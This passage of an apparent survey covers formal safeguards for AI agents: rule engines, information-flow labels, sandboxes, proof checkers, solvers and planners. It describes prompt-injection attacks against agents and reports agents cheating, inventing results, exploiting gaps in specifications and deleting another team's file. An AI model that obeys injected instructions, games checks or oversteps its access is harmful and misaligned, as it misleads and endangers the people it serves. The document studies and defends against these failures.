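Because of the last condition, the engine blocks a call if it can't read a fact it needs, such as the status of an order. The researchers proved that, for every possible history, the engine's code gives the same answer as the mathematical definition. Lean checks this proof once, when a programmer builds the rule set, so the engine doesn't have to prove anything while handling a customer's request.

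The proof depends on several assumptions that it does not establish. The rules have to match what the company intended, the software that reads the database has to report its contents correctly, and every action with consequences has to pass through the engine. The customer's agreement also has to be recorded accurately from the conversation. In the experiments, a separate language model stood in for the confirmation screen, and an audit found that some of its confirmations were wrong.

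The researchers tested LeanGuard on five models from Alibaba's Qwen family, which have 0.8 billion to 27 billion weights and are small compared with frontier models. They wrote 45 rules, in 583 lines, covering 43 tools for τ²-Bench's shop, airline and telephone company. Without the engine, the models made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed data, in 28 of 1,390 conversations. This is an undercount because the researchers could not check afterwards whether customers had consented. With the engine, the models made no forbidden calls that changed data, because it is designed to block them. In twice as many conversations with the engine running, it stopped 338 attempts to change data without the customer's confirmation.

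The models completed slightly fewer tasks with the rule engine. They completed 72.7% without it, 68.9% when it refused calls without explanation, and 70.9% when it returned the broken rule and a hint. Chance could explain the gap between 72.7% and 70.9%. Agents that received a reason for a refusal later carried out 9.1% of the refused actions properly, compared with 5.5% for agents that received none. The explanation helped, but agents still did not properly carry out most of the refused actions.

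A rule engine can also change a call instead of refusing it. LeanGuard can search for a nearby call that the rules allow and prove that they allow it. The researchers ran this search on 252 refusals caused by a wrong value in the call. It found an acceptable alternative for 88, usually within two milliseconds, and most often by sending a refund to the original payment method. They ran the search after the conversations were over, so nobody knows yet how customers or agents would respond.

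A second benchmark, DTap, tests prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in the text that an agent reads. With LeanGuard, the success rate fell from 57.9% to 5.9% for attacks placed directly in the user's message, and from 22.3% to 3.8% for attacks hidden in other material. But the agents' success at legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, because the rules in this test let them read records but not change them. Because an agent that can't change anything is easy to protect, the better evidence comes from the telephone company, whose customers' requests rarely required a change. There, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%, while success at legitimate tasks stayed at about 75%.

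In the 289 attacks that still succeeded, the engine allowed no changes to the data. The harm was in what the agent wrote, such as a false bill amount or a request for the customer's passport details, and an engine that checks tool calls can't prevent this.

### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and its data through the same channel, as *SPA* (2026) explains. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes an attack on programming assistants that exploits this. The attacker posts a comment on a company's public code, asking for information from its private code. An agent with access to both reads the comment while working through a list of reported problems, and publishes the private information in its reply.

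Information-flow control can stop such an attack without recognising it. Every piece of data carries one label for whether its source is trusted and another for who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result counts as trusted only if every source is trusted, and only people who could read all the sources may read it. Before each tool call, a rule engine checks the labels and allows the call, blocks it or asks the user.

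Microsoft's example with email involves no attacker. Alex asks an agent to answer his messages. Priya has sent him the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who isn't supposed to see them yet, has written to ask about them. Once the agent has read both messages, the label on anything it writes is:

readers = {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

Marco isn't in the result, so the agent can't send him the reply without asking Alex. If Priya had copied Marco on her message, the result would have been {Alex, Marco}, and the agent could have sent the reply without asking.

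In a simple version of this scheme, everything an agent does after reading one email from a stranger counts as untrusted, so the engine blocks any further action with consequences. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that addresses part of this problem by giving the model that plans the work a placeholder instead of the untrusted text.

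If a user asks the agent to read the latest emails and add any meeting they propose to the calendar, FIDES stores the emails under a placeholder such as `emails_0`. The planning model asks a second model, which has no tools, whether the emails contain a meeting request, and software restricts the answer to yes or no. If the answer is yes, the second model copies the meeting details into another placeholder, which the planning model passes to the calendar tool without reading the details. An instruction hidden in the emails can corrupt the yes-or-no answer or the meeting details, but the planning model never reads the instruction.

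CaMeL, a related design from the same year, is stricter. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, note that nothing a CaMeL agent reads can change its plan, whereas the planning model in FIDES may open a placeholder if it accepts the restrictions that follow. Neither design ensures that the hidden data is true. As *SPA* points out, an attacker may not need an instruction. An agent can follow the user's plan exactly and still pay an invoice into the attacker's account if the attacker supplied the account number. To prevent that, the rules must also require the account number to come from a trusted source.

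Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a set of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with planted attacks. Of these attacks, 152 succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its rules turned off, and none with them on. But task completion fell from 98.8% to 52.5% in banking and from 93.3% to 47.6% in messaging. Some failures were intended, because many banking tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file that the rules treat as untrusted. Others occurred because the model mishandled placeholders, which a better model did less often. With o1, a later OpenAI model that is also now old, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks, up from 41% with GPT-4o.

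Kolluri and colleagues object to the comparison behind such figures because a company would rarely let the ordinary agent make payments unsupervised. They argue that the fair comparison is with an agent that asks a person before every action with consequences. By that measure, the labels save people work. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the agent that always asked completed 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks without any human approval, while FIDES completed 50.1%. A new version that tells the planning model the rules, so that it can plan around them, completed 59.1%. It can also ask the user to vouch for a whole email, so an email containing ten errands needs one approval instead of ten.

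Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, proved a more general result and checked the proof by computer. Suppose that when an agent first reads untrusted text, a rule engine permanently withdraws every tool that an injected instruction could use. Attackers can then learn no more from the messages they receive than they could from an agent that ignores injected instructions. The proof assumes that the agent's plan is fixed before it reads anything untrusted, that each injected instruction triggers a single call, and that the secret data don't affect when the model obeys. It doesn't show that the agent remains useful. For example, an agent can't answer an email it has read if the engine has withdrawn its tool for sending mail.

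Letting a person approve the message avoids that problem, but if Alice approves the use of the email tool, a manipulated model can use her approval to send her private data before it sends her reply. Dongol showed that she has to approve the exact message. Even then, an attacker who can time the replies may learn whether the private data match what she wrote.

### Agents with a shell

Most of these defences assume that a rule engine can determine what a call will do from the call itself. That is true of `cancel_ticket`, but a general-purpose agent usually has a shell, which runs whatever command the model writes. The effect of a command such as `bash build.sh` depends on the contents of the file and on anything the script downloads. LeanGuard blocks commands whose effects it can't determine, including 2,728 shell commands in the DTap tests. Dongol's proof excludes agents whose model chooses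 each call as it goes along, because they have no fixed plan.

Commercial coding agents limit what they do in a shell mainly through permission prompts and sandboxes. Permission prompts depend on someone reading them. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that users approve about 93% of Claude Code's prompts and pay less attention as the prompts accumulate. A fixed sandbox rule either always allows a website or always blocks it. Blocking the site is a nuisance because fetching a web page is normally harmless, but allowing it is unsafe because an agent can put a secret in the address it requests.

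Flowsh, a research system built largely at Microsoft, extends labels to the shell by watching what a command does instead of predicting it. It runs the command in a sandbox and records every file the command opens and every server it contacts. Changes to files go into a temporary layer, and Flowsh copies them to the real disk only if the labels permit it or the user agrees. It can't take back a message that has left the computer, so it checks network requests before they go out. It also stores the labels with the files, so an untrusted download is still untrusted when a different agent opens it later.

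The researchers compared Flowsh with a permissive sandbox that asked the user about every action it couldn't show to be safe. On 17 office tasks, Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task, but the agent's completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower. On Terminal-Bench, a set of technical tasks, it needed 22.5 times fewer approvals, and the completion rate was 9.7 points lower. None of 19 prompt-injection attacks succeeded, even when the researchers let the attacker dictate everything the model wrote after the injection. This is the strongest evidence that explicit rules can protect an agent with broad abilities. The rules cover where data come from and where they go, so nobody had to list the agent's possible tasks.

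Those rules still depend on somebody deciding which sources to trust. The example settings treat shared software repositories as trusted, so a malicious package could get through if the user asked for it. Flowsh also gives one label to everything from a large site such as GitHub, which hosts both reliable and hostile material.

Labels also don't prevent an agent's own mistakes. Kolluri and colleagues state that their guarantees don't cover invented facts or misunderstood tasks. In the tests described earlier, an agent deleted another team's 9,100 MB file while clearing space. It may have read nothing untrusted beforehand. If so, Flowsh's example rules would have allowed the deletion as long as the sandbox let the agent write to that location.

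## Verifiers that check proofs, programs and statements

A verifier is a program that checks whether a proof, program or statement meets a formal specification. A company needs one to check whether an agent's code works or whether its answer to a customer agrees with company policy, because permission rules and labels only limit what the agent may access. If a sound verifier accepts a program, the program has the specified property in every possible case, including those nobody thought to test. But the specification may omit something people care about, which is the source of most problems with verifiers.

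### Accepting a proof from a source nobody trusts

Finding two whole numbers larger than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but checking that 83 × 97 works takes one multiplication, and the check is just as reliable when the numbers come from an untrustworthy source. Proofs are similar. In a fully written-out proof, each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so a program can check the steps one at a time without working out where they lead. Finding the proof is much harder, because at every point there are many possible steps and most of them don't lead to a proof.

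Lean is a proof assistant. People or AI systems write proofs in its language, leaving out routine steps, and Lean's software expands these into completely explicit proofs. A small program called the kernel then checks every step. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes the kernel as the trusted component that every proof has to pass. The rest of the software can be complicated and full of bugs, and a language model that writes proofs can make mistakes, because the kernel rejects the faulty proofs that result.

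SMT solvers and model checkers also appear in most work on software. An SMT solver takes a set of logical conditions, for instance about numbers or lists, and looks for values that satisfy all of them. To prove that a program never refunds more than $200 without approval, a verifier has the solver search for a case in which it does. If the solver establishes that no such case exists, the property holds. A model checker explores the states that a system can reach. A bounded model checker covers every run up to a chosen number of steps, but *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* points out that a clean result for 50 steps guarantees nothing about the 51st.

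Kernels, like other programs, have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), the kernel had failed to check one part of certain definitions, which allowed a proof of a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved. A version of the independently written checker nanoda that was a week out of date also accepted the proof, because of an unrelated bug. Lean's developers posted a fix an hour after receiving the report. An AI system from OpenAI then helped them find more mistakes in the kernel, all of which nanoda caught.

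The developers responded by proving properties of the checkers themselves. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a checker with a proof that everything it accepts holds in a model built from set theory. Claude wrote the checker and the proof under Breitner's close supervision, and Lean's official kernel checked the proof. Two assumptions remain. The first is that the compiler translated con-leche correctly into machine code. To reduce the risk of a compiler error, Breitner produced a second version, con-ron, in a different programming language. The second assumption is that the set theory is consistent. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) cites the known result that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when standard set theory is consistent with infinitely many very large infinite sets added. This is a mild assumption by the standards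 of software security.

Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to. But leading models sometimes cheat on ordinary tasks, so it seems sensible to use several checkers when a capable model wrote the proof.

### A sorting routine that loses its input

Suppose a company asks an agent to write a routine that sorts a list of numbers, and to prove it correct. An engineer supplies this specification:

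```
for every list xs:
    sort(xs) is in ascending order
```

The agent returns this routine:

```
sort(xs):
    return []
```

Suppose an engineer specifies only that a sorting routine must return a list in ascending order. A routine that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order. The proof takes one line and every sound verifier will accept it, yet the routine discards the customer's data. The verifier worked correctly, and the fault lies with the engineer, who didn't specify that the output must contain the same numbers as the input because no human programmer would have needed to be told.

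The first repairs that come to mind don't quite work. If the engineer adds that the output must be as long as the input, the routine can return a list of zeros. If she adds instead that the two lists must contain the same numbers, it can turn [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3] and lose a duplicate. The output has to contain each number the right number of times:

```
for every list xs:
    sort(xs) is in ascending order, and
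    each number occurs in sort(xs) exactly as often as in xs
```

For [3, 1, 3], only [1, 3, 3] now passes. Every list of numbers has exactly one output that satisfies both conditions, so no wrong answer can pass. The specification still doesn't limit running time. A routine that tried every ordering until it found the sorted one would meet the specification, but at a billion orderings a second it could take longer than the age of the universe to sort 30 numbers.

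A specification can also be wrong in a less dangerous way, by being false and so impossible to prove. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. The lines look right, but the statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Attempts to prove it would fail, which would eventually lead someone to the mistake. The proof for the weak sorting specification succeeds, so no failure reveals the gap. Developers who train a model by rewarding accepted proofs also reward it for finding gaps like this in specifications.

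### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The best-known test of all this came in November 2026. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function, a function closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. It came with a four-page note and no paper, as Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, observed. The proof itself was 17 million lines of Lean. Someone who read a line every second, without sleeping, would finish in about six and a half months. (It isn't the longest piece of Lean in existence. De Moura lists one of more than 50 million lines.)

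The next day the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. The community had checked four things, which Xena had set out the week before the proof's release: whether the formal statement is really the Riemann hypothesis, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that exact statement, and whether independent checkers accept the proof.

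Only the question about the statement needs human judgment. In ordinary notation, it reads:

if ζ(s) = 0, and s is not −2, −4, −6, …, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2

The formal version is part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Loeffler and Stoll described it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), sixteen months before the proof appeared, so nobody could have adjusted it to make the proof easier. According to Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, an early version omitted the condition that s is not 1. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, and the construction happens to give about −0.977 there. If the value had been 0, the statement would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers. Two other mathematicians noticed the problem. The omission did no harm because the value isn't 0, but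 specialists had still made a mistake in a one-line statement.

The release also contains proofs of four other theorems, most of them about a wider family of functions. A reader has to go through about twenty lines to understand all five statements. Those lines depend on Mathlib's definitions, which experts have vetted over several years.

Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the fully explicit proof fills 61.6 gigabytes. The checker Nanoda verified it in under 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and another checker, con-leche, took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64. The theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. The checkers worked on an exported file of inert data, so malicious code hidden in the 17 million lines could not have interfered with them. Rubinstein (2026) repeated the main checks at the University of Waterloo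 in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. A few days later, Luke Sernau worked with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines, and six kernels accepted that version as well.

So the hypothesis is true, and people with no way to inspect Claude's reasoning could establish this within a day. The check did not explain why the hypothesis is true. Rubinstein has been writing an account for human readers with the help of several AI systems. His 265-page draft of 22 November still reduced the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proved outright. The check also gave no information about Claude's character. A deceptive model could have produced the same file, and the kernels would have accepted it.

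The Riemann hypothesis has a short statement that mathematicians have agreed on for over 150 years, which makes it much easier to check what a formal proof of it establishes. This is harder for the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of the theory of symmetry. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof, but to know what it establishes, somebody must read about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena reports having met nobody who claims to have checked the most intricate of them carefully. By far the strongest evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem. A specification of safe conduct for a general-purpose agent would probably be at least as long, and people would disagree about the definitions.

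### Proving that software works

Most programs contain loops, and a verifier can't check a loop by running it, because the number of repetitions may be unlimited. It needs a loop invariant, a statement that stays true however often the loop repeats. Take a shop that gives $50 refunds, at most ten a day:

```
count = 0
total = 0
while count < 10 and another_request():
    total = total + 50
    count = count + 1
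```

The owner wants proof that the total never exceeds $500. The statement "total ≤ 500" is too weak to serve as the invariant, because the verifier has to check every state it allows, including total = 500 with count = 3. The program never reaches that state, but from there the next repetition would bring the total to 550. A stronger statement works: "total = 50 × count, and count ≤ 10". It is true at the start, when both numbers are 0. If it is true before a repetition, it is true afterwards, since the loop runs only when count is below 10 and then adds 50 to total and 1 to count. It also implies that the total is at most 500. Checking these three conditions is routine, but finding the statement takes some ingenuity, and no algorithm can do it for every program.

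Language models are good at guessing invariants, and a wrong guess does little damage. *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification*, from June 2026, describes VeriBMC, which combines open language models with ESBMC, an established verifier for C programs. ESBMC first tries to verify the program as it stands. A symbolic routine then compares the program's variables and constants in pairs and keeps every relation that ESBMC can prove. A language model proposes an invariant only if those relations aren't enough. ESBMC tests each proposal and returns the result to the model, which tries again.

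The researchers ran five models on 499 benchmark problems. The best, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, solved 431 (86.4%). The symbolic routine handled 75 problems without calling a model, and it helped weak models most. Llama-3.1-8B solved 307 problems alone and 342 with symbolic help. VeriBMC reports "unknown" for a problem it can't solve, so the best configuration's 68 failures take up somebody's time but don't produce false proofs. Each problem came with the property to prove, so the experiment did not test whether a model can decide what a program should do.

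Larger projects have followed the same pattern. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean*, a talk from March, that a general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and proved the result correct for every possible input. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes work on cryptographic code used in production. Software translated the code into Lean, libraries of formal cryptography supplied the specifications, and two AI systems wrote the proofs for the kernel to check. Both subjects suit this approach because there is little room for argument about the goal. A compressed file should expand into the original, and a cryptographic routine should compute a particular mathematical function.

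In *Lean Squad*, Syme (2026) also left the specifications to AI. Agents working on three existing programs produced more than 1,200 checked theorems with almost no human labour. That number is hard to interpret because agents that choose their own theorems can choose easy ones. The agents also found real bugs in a drone's autopilot, which is better evidence that the specifications captured something useful.

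Livshits (2026), in *LLMs + Security = Trouble*, doubts that this fits the way people now write software. Many developers accept whatever the AI suggests, and they are likely to do the same when asked to confirm a specification, so the person meant to be the safeguard becomes the weakest point. He discusses Astrogator, a system designed to make confirmation easier by showing users a formal query in fairly natural language, though they still have to read it. On 1,260 programs for 21 administrative tasks, Astrogator verified 83% of the correct programs and identified 92% of the incorrect ones.

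His worry applies most to routine code. A bank or a cryptography project can employ someone to read twenty lines carefully, which is much less work than reviewing the whole program. But a developer who asks for a new feature every ten minutes won't read them, and neither will most users of a general-purpose agent.

### Checking what an agent did

Verifiers can also check a record of an agent's behaviour. The usual alternative is a second language model acting as a judge. *FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, February 2026) introduced a system that splits the judgment into small parts. A language model breaks the user's request into simple facts. Ordinary code reads some of these from the record, such as prices and dates, and a language model answers yes-or-no questions about the others. The system then writes the user's requirements as formal rules in Dafny, a language for verified programs,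 and Z3, an SMT solver, checks whether the facts satisfy them.

In the researchers' example, a user asks for a trip to Paris that costs at most $800 and, if it involves a flight, has a hotel booking that starts on the day of arrival. The agent books a $450 flight that arrives on 16 March and a $300 hotel from 15 March. The total of $750 is within the budget, but FormalJudge rejects the trip because the hotel booking starts a day early.

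The user asked to check in on the day of arrival, but the formal rule in this example only requires check-in to be no earlier than arrival. A hotel booked from 20 March would satisfy the rule and leave the traveller without a bed for four nights. This is a toy example, but the rule has the same kind of gap as the sorting specification, and the solver cannot detect it.

The researchers tested FormalJudge on records from seven agent models and three benchmarks, which covered harmful actions, complicated user requirements, and agents that invent results rather than admit failure. It outperformed plain model judges by an average of 16.6%. A judge with 7 billion weights detected over 90% of the deceptions of a model ten times its size. When agents used the formal verdicts to revise their work, their accuracy rose from 70.7% to 99.8% over three rounds, whereas feedback from model judges did not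 improve it.

The researchers took the correct verdicts from a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, rather than from human judges. Each model assessed every record three times. The scores therefore measure agreement with other language models. Claude Opus 4.5 was also the plain judge in the main comparison, and on one benchmark it agreed with the vote in only 53% to 72% of cases, depending on the agent, although it had supplied a third of the votes. That makes the reference look rather unstable. The experiment is decent evidence that a judge does better when it answers small questions and leaves the logic to a solver, but weaker evidence about how often FormalJudge is right.

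### Checking what a model says

Amazon's ARC system checks statements against a written policy. Livshits describes two stages. Before the system goes into use, a language model translates the policy into logic, and a person can guide and correct the translation. Once it is in use, a language model translates each statement a chatbot makes into logic, and a solver determines whether the statement follows from the policy.

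Suppose the shop's policy is that customers may return unused goods within 30 days. The formal version is:

days ≤ 30 and unused → returnable

A customer writes that she bought a kettle three weeks ago, and the chatbot replies that she can return it. The solver searches for a case in which everything she said is true and the reply is false, and finds one in which she has used the kettle. The reply therefore doesn't follow, and the harness can have the chatbot ask whether she has used it.

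The translation is the risky part, so when correctness matters most, ARC translates the same statement several times and checks whether the results are logically equivalent. If each translation had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, two would both be wrong in only 0.25% of cases, and the comparison would miss this only if both contained the same error. But translations by the same model are unlikely to be independent, because a model that mistranslates a sentence once may well do so again.

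In its developers' tests, ARC's soundness was above 99%, which means it very rarely declared a statement valid when it wasn't. The figure doesn't measure how many valid statements ARC failed to confirm, and Livshits notes that people still have to handle a significant share of cases. The figure also can't show that the policy was sensible or that the customer told the truth about her kettle.

Some statements cannot be translated into rules. Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains*, built a checker for reports on damaged medical devices. For structured details (dates, serial numbers and measurements), a program compares the draft with the source documents, and it can recognise "2024-11-03" and "03.11.2024" as the same day. For free text, such as a description of how a device failed, a neural network measures similarity of meaning.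 The system detected over 83% of invented structured details and 72% of invented claims in free text. The program may have missed the remaining structured details because software must first find them in the prose.

### Why translation stays uncertain

All these systems have a formalisation step, which translates a rule or claim from ordinary language into logic or code. The error rate of this step depends heavily on the material. ARC's figure suggests a false-approval rate below 1% when people have already tidied up the policy. Other published translations are much less careful. OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of the theorems in its October 2026 collection, and Xena found that in around 38 cases (13%) the code didn't state the main theorem of the accompanying paper, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. In one case, the paper announces a proof of a conjecture from 1960, while the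 code proves one of the conjecture's corollaries. A reader who saw only that "the proof is checked in Lean" could easily think the code proves more than it does.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that the difficulty is fundamental. They distinguish two tasks. In the first, people already have a correct formal statement, and an AI must find any proof of it that Lean accepts. In the second, the AI must faithfully translate a whole text, including its definitions and arguments. A proof that Lean accepts completes the first task but doesn't show that the translation is faithful, because the AI may have replaced a faulty argument with a sound one without saying so. One of their examples is OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. They maintain that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one,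 which is a separate question from whether the theorem in Lean is true.

They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical text is, in the general case, even harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve. That theorem covers all possible texts, so it doesn't imply that translating a refund policy will often fail. In practice, translations are uncertain because a program would need a formal version of what the author meant to check one mechanically, and that version is what the translation is supposed to produce. A person or a neural network therefore has to read the English and judge the translation, and that judgment can be wrong.

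People can make the errors rarer by trying a specification on small cases. Anyone who had asked whether [] was an acceptable way to sort [3, 1] would have found the sorting mistake at once. In *Safeguarded AI*, the plan of a British government research programme, Ammann expects trust to rest increasingly on specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proofs. The programme funds tools that show people edge cases and hidden assumptions. Better language models should also help, both by translating and by finding faults in translations. These methods can make the error rate low, but they don't prove that a specification matches what people intended.

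### Proofs about the network itself

When a verifier accepts a model's output, it establishes something about that output only. To prove a property of the network itself, a verifier must include the weights in the mathematical problem and cover a whole range of inputs at once. Many networks consist of units that pass a number on if it is positive and output zero otherwise. Each unit gives two cases, so a network with 300 units can have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 10⁹⁰, and the verifier must rule out nearly all of them without checking each one.

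In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues used a solver called Reluplex to prove properties of 300-unit neural networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. They proved, for example, that when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed, the network will not report that the way is clear. They could write down this safety property because each network had only five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, and all five have an exact physical meaning.

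Researchers have since checked much bigger networks, but for weaker properties. The 2022 Verification of Neural Networks Competition included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. Entrants had to prove that tiny changes to a particular photograph could not change the network's answer. Such a proof does not show that the answer was right, and it does not cover other photographs. Wadhwa and colleagues applied their method to language models with 70 billion weights, and it bounds the probability of a bad response to a single prompt.

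A model with 70 billion weights is not hopelessly far from the frontier in size. Kimi K2, an open model from 2025, has about a trillion, some 14 times as many. The gap in what people can prove is far wider. Their proofs could cover every situation of a certain kind in the air for a network of 300 units, but only one prompt for the model with 70 billion weights.

Ammann's programme is trying to get round part of this difficulty with certificates, which are mathematical objects that are hard to find but easy to check. The standard example is a Lyapunov function, which gives every state of a system a number that falls as the system runs, like the height of a marble rolling down the side of a bowl. If such a function exists, the system settles down. One neural network could control a power grid while another learned a candidate function, and a verifier would only have to check that the number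 always falls. That check requires equations for the grid, which engineers have. Nobody has equations for the customers, colleagues and strangers' web pages that a general-purpose agent deals with.

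## Planners that search over explicit states and actions

Many jobs can be described much more crudely than a power grid, by listing where things are, what an agent may do, and what each action changes. A planner is a program that searches such a description for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Planning matters for safety because commands that are harmless individually can do damage in the wrong order. For example, an agent might delete the old copy of a database and then find that the new disk is too small.

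### Two items and one gripper

Suppose a robot has to carry a kettle and a toaster from a storeroom to a counter, and can hold only one thing at a time. A state records where the robot, the kettle and the toaster are. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the robot can take it, and effects, which are the facts the action changes.

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
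| Pick up an item | The item is where the robot is, and the gripper is empty | The item is in the gripper |
| Put down an item | The item is in the gripper | The item is where the robot is, and the gripper is empty |
| Move | None | The robot is at the other place |

The goal is any state with both items at the counter. There are only 16 possible states, so a program can search them all. It starts from the storeroom and lists every state one action away: the robot is holding the kettle, holding the toaster, or standing at the counter with nothing. Then it lists the new states two actions away, and so on. The goal first appears after seven actions: pick up the kettle, move, put it down, move back, pick up the toaster, move, put it down. No shorter plan exists, because the search would have found it earlier. If the goal had been to hold both items at once, the program would have run out of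 new states without reaching it, which would prove that no plan exists.

Validating a plan is easier than finding one, since a validator only checks the actions in a given plan one at a time. Given "pick up the kettle, pick up the toaster, move, put both down", it rejects the second action because the gripper isn't empty. The difference in effort grows quickly with the number of items. With 30 items there are about 34 billion states, but the shortest plan has only 119 actions to check.

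Planners cope with large problems by estimating how far each state is from the goal and exploring the most promising states first. In the shop, each item in the storeroom needs at least one pick-up and one put-down, so at least four actions remain at the start. *LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026) explains that if an estimate never exceeds the true cost, as here, a standard search method called A* is certain to return a lowest-cost plan whenever one exists.

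These guarantees apply only to the description of the world that the planner is given. If a kettle is full of boiling water but the description omits this, the planner can produce a plan that tips it, and the validator will accept that plan.

### LLM-Modulo

In 2024 many researchers thought language models would need this kind of help indefinitely. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) argued that models retrieve plausible plans rather than work them out. GPT-4 was the best model tested, but on average only about 12% of its plans ran without errors and reached the goal. Models were no better at checking answers. When GPT-4 criticised its own answers to a type of map-colouring problem, the results got worse because it rejected correct answers it had found by luck.

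They proposed a loop in which the model suggests a plan and a set of critics examines it. Hard critics test correctness, and for a planning problem the hard critic can be VAL, the standard validator. Soft critics, which can be language models, judge matters such as style. If a hard critic finds an error, software reports it to the model, which tries again. People help write the description of the domain once but take no part in the loop.

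Any plan the validator accepts is valid, however unreliable the model is, provided the description is right. But the loop succeeds only if the model generates a valid plan. With up to 15 rounds of feedback, the success rate reached 82% in Blocksworld, where the task is to restack blocks, and 70% in a delivery domain. In a version of Blocksworld with misleading names, the validator still rejected bad plans, but the success rate reached only about 10%.

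Kambhampati and colleagues deliberately had the model search for plans and used critics to check them. A simpler hybrid would use the model only to translate a request for a classical planner. They preferred critics because several critics are easier to combine than several planners, and because a critic can examine kinds of plan that no planner could have produced. They also conceded that an ordinary planner is far more efficient on any problem it can handle.

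### Frontier models against classical planners

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) soon contradicted the claim that models can't plan. It tested models on eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, with 45 newly generated tasks in each so that no model could have seen the answers. Some tasks were large, with up to 477 blocks to restack. Each model had one attempt per task and no tools, and the plan validator VAL checked every plan. The symbolic planners used for comparison had 30 minutes per task and a small amount of memory. A repeat of the test replaced every meaningful name with a random string, which makes no difference to a symbolic planner.

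| System | Tasks solved out of 360 | With disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is no longer a leading model, beat two of the competition's winners, but its lead did not hold for every type of task. It solved all 45 tasks about collecting spanners, compared with Scorpion Maidu's 30, but only 16 of those about planetary rovers, compared with Scorpion Maidu's 31.

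When names were disguised, DeepSeek-R1 solved 41% fewer tasks, GPT-5 26% fewer and Gemini 3.1 Pro 6% fewer. Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the domains from their structure, so memory may have helped there. In the other four domains it solved only seven fewer tasks in total, which is hard to explain if it was merely recalling plans. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) reports a much larger drop than Gemini's in Blocksworld, where renaming everything cut valid plans from 67.5% to 40%. The weakness therefore still exists in some models, but the trend in the table suggests that it shrinks as models improve.

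Other weaknesses may be harder to fix. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) included ten tasks with no solution, and models recognised this in only 32 of 360 attempts. The paper also compared writing a complete plan in advance with acting step by step, where one impossible action ended the attempt. The best result was 31 of 40 solvable tasks with a complete plan and 16 when acting step by step. The step-by-step agents could have planned before acting but mostly didn't, and they checked the current state before only 7.3% of their actions. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and their cheaper versions, none of which had training in long reasoning, so we can probably infer little about current agents from these results.

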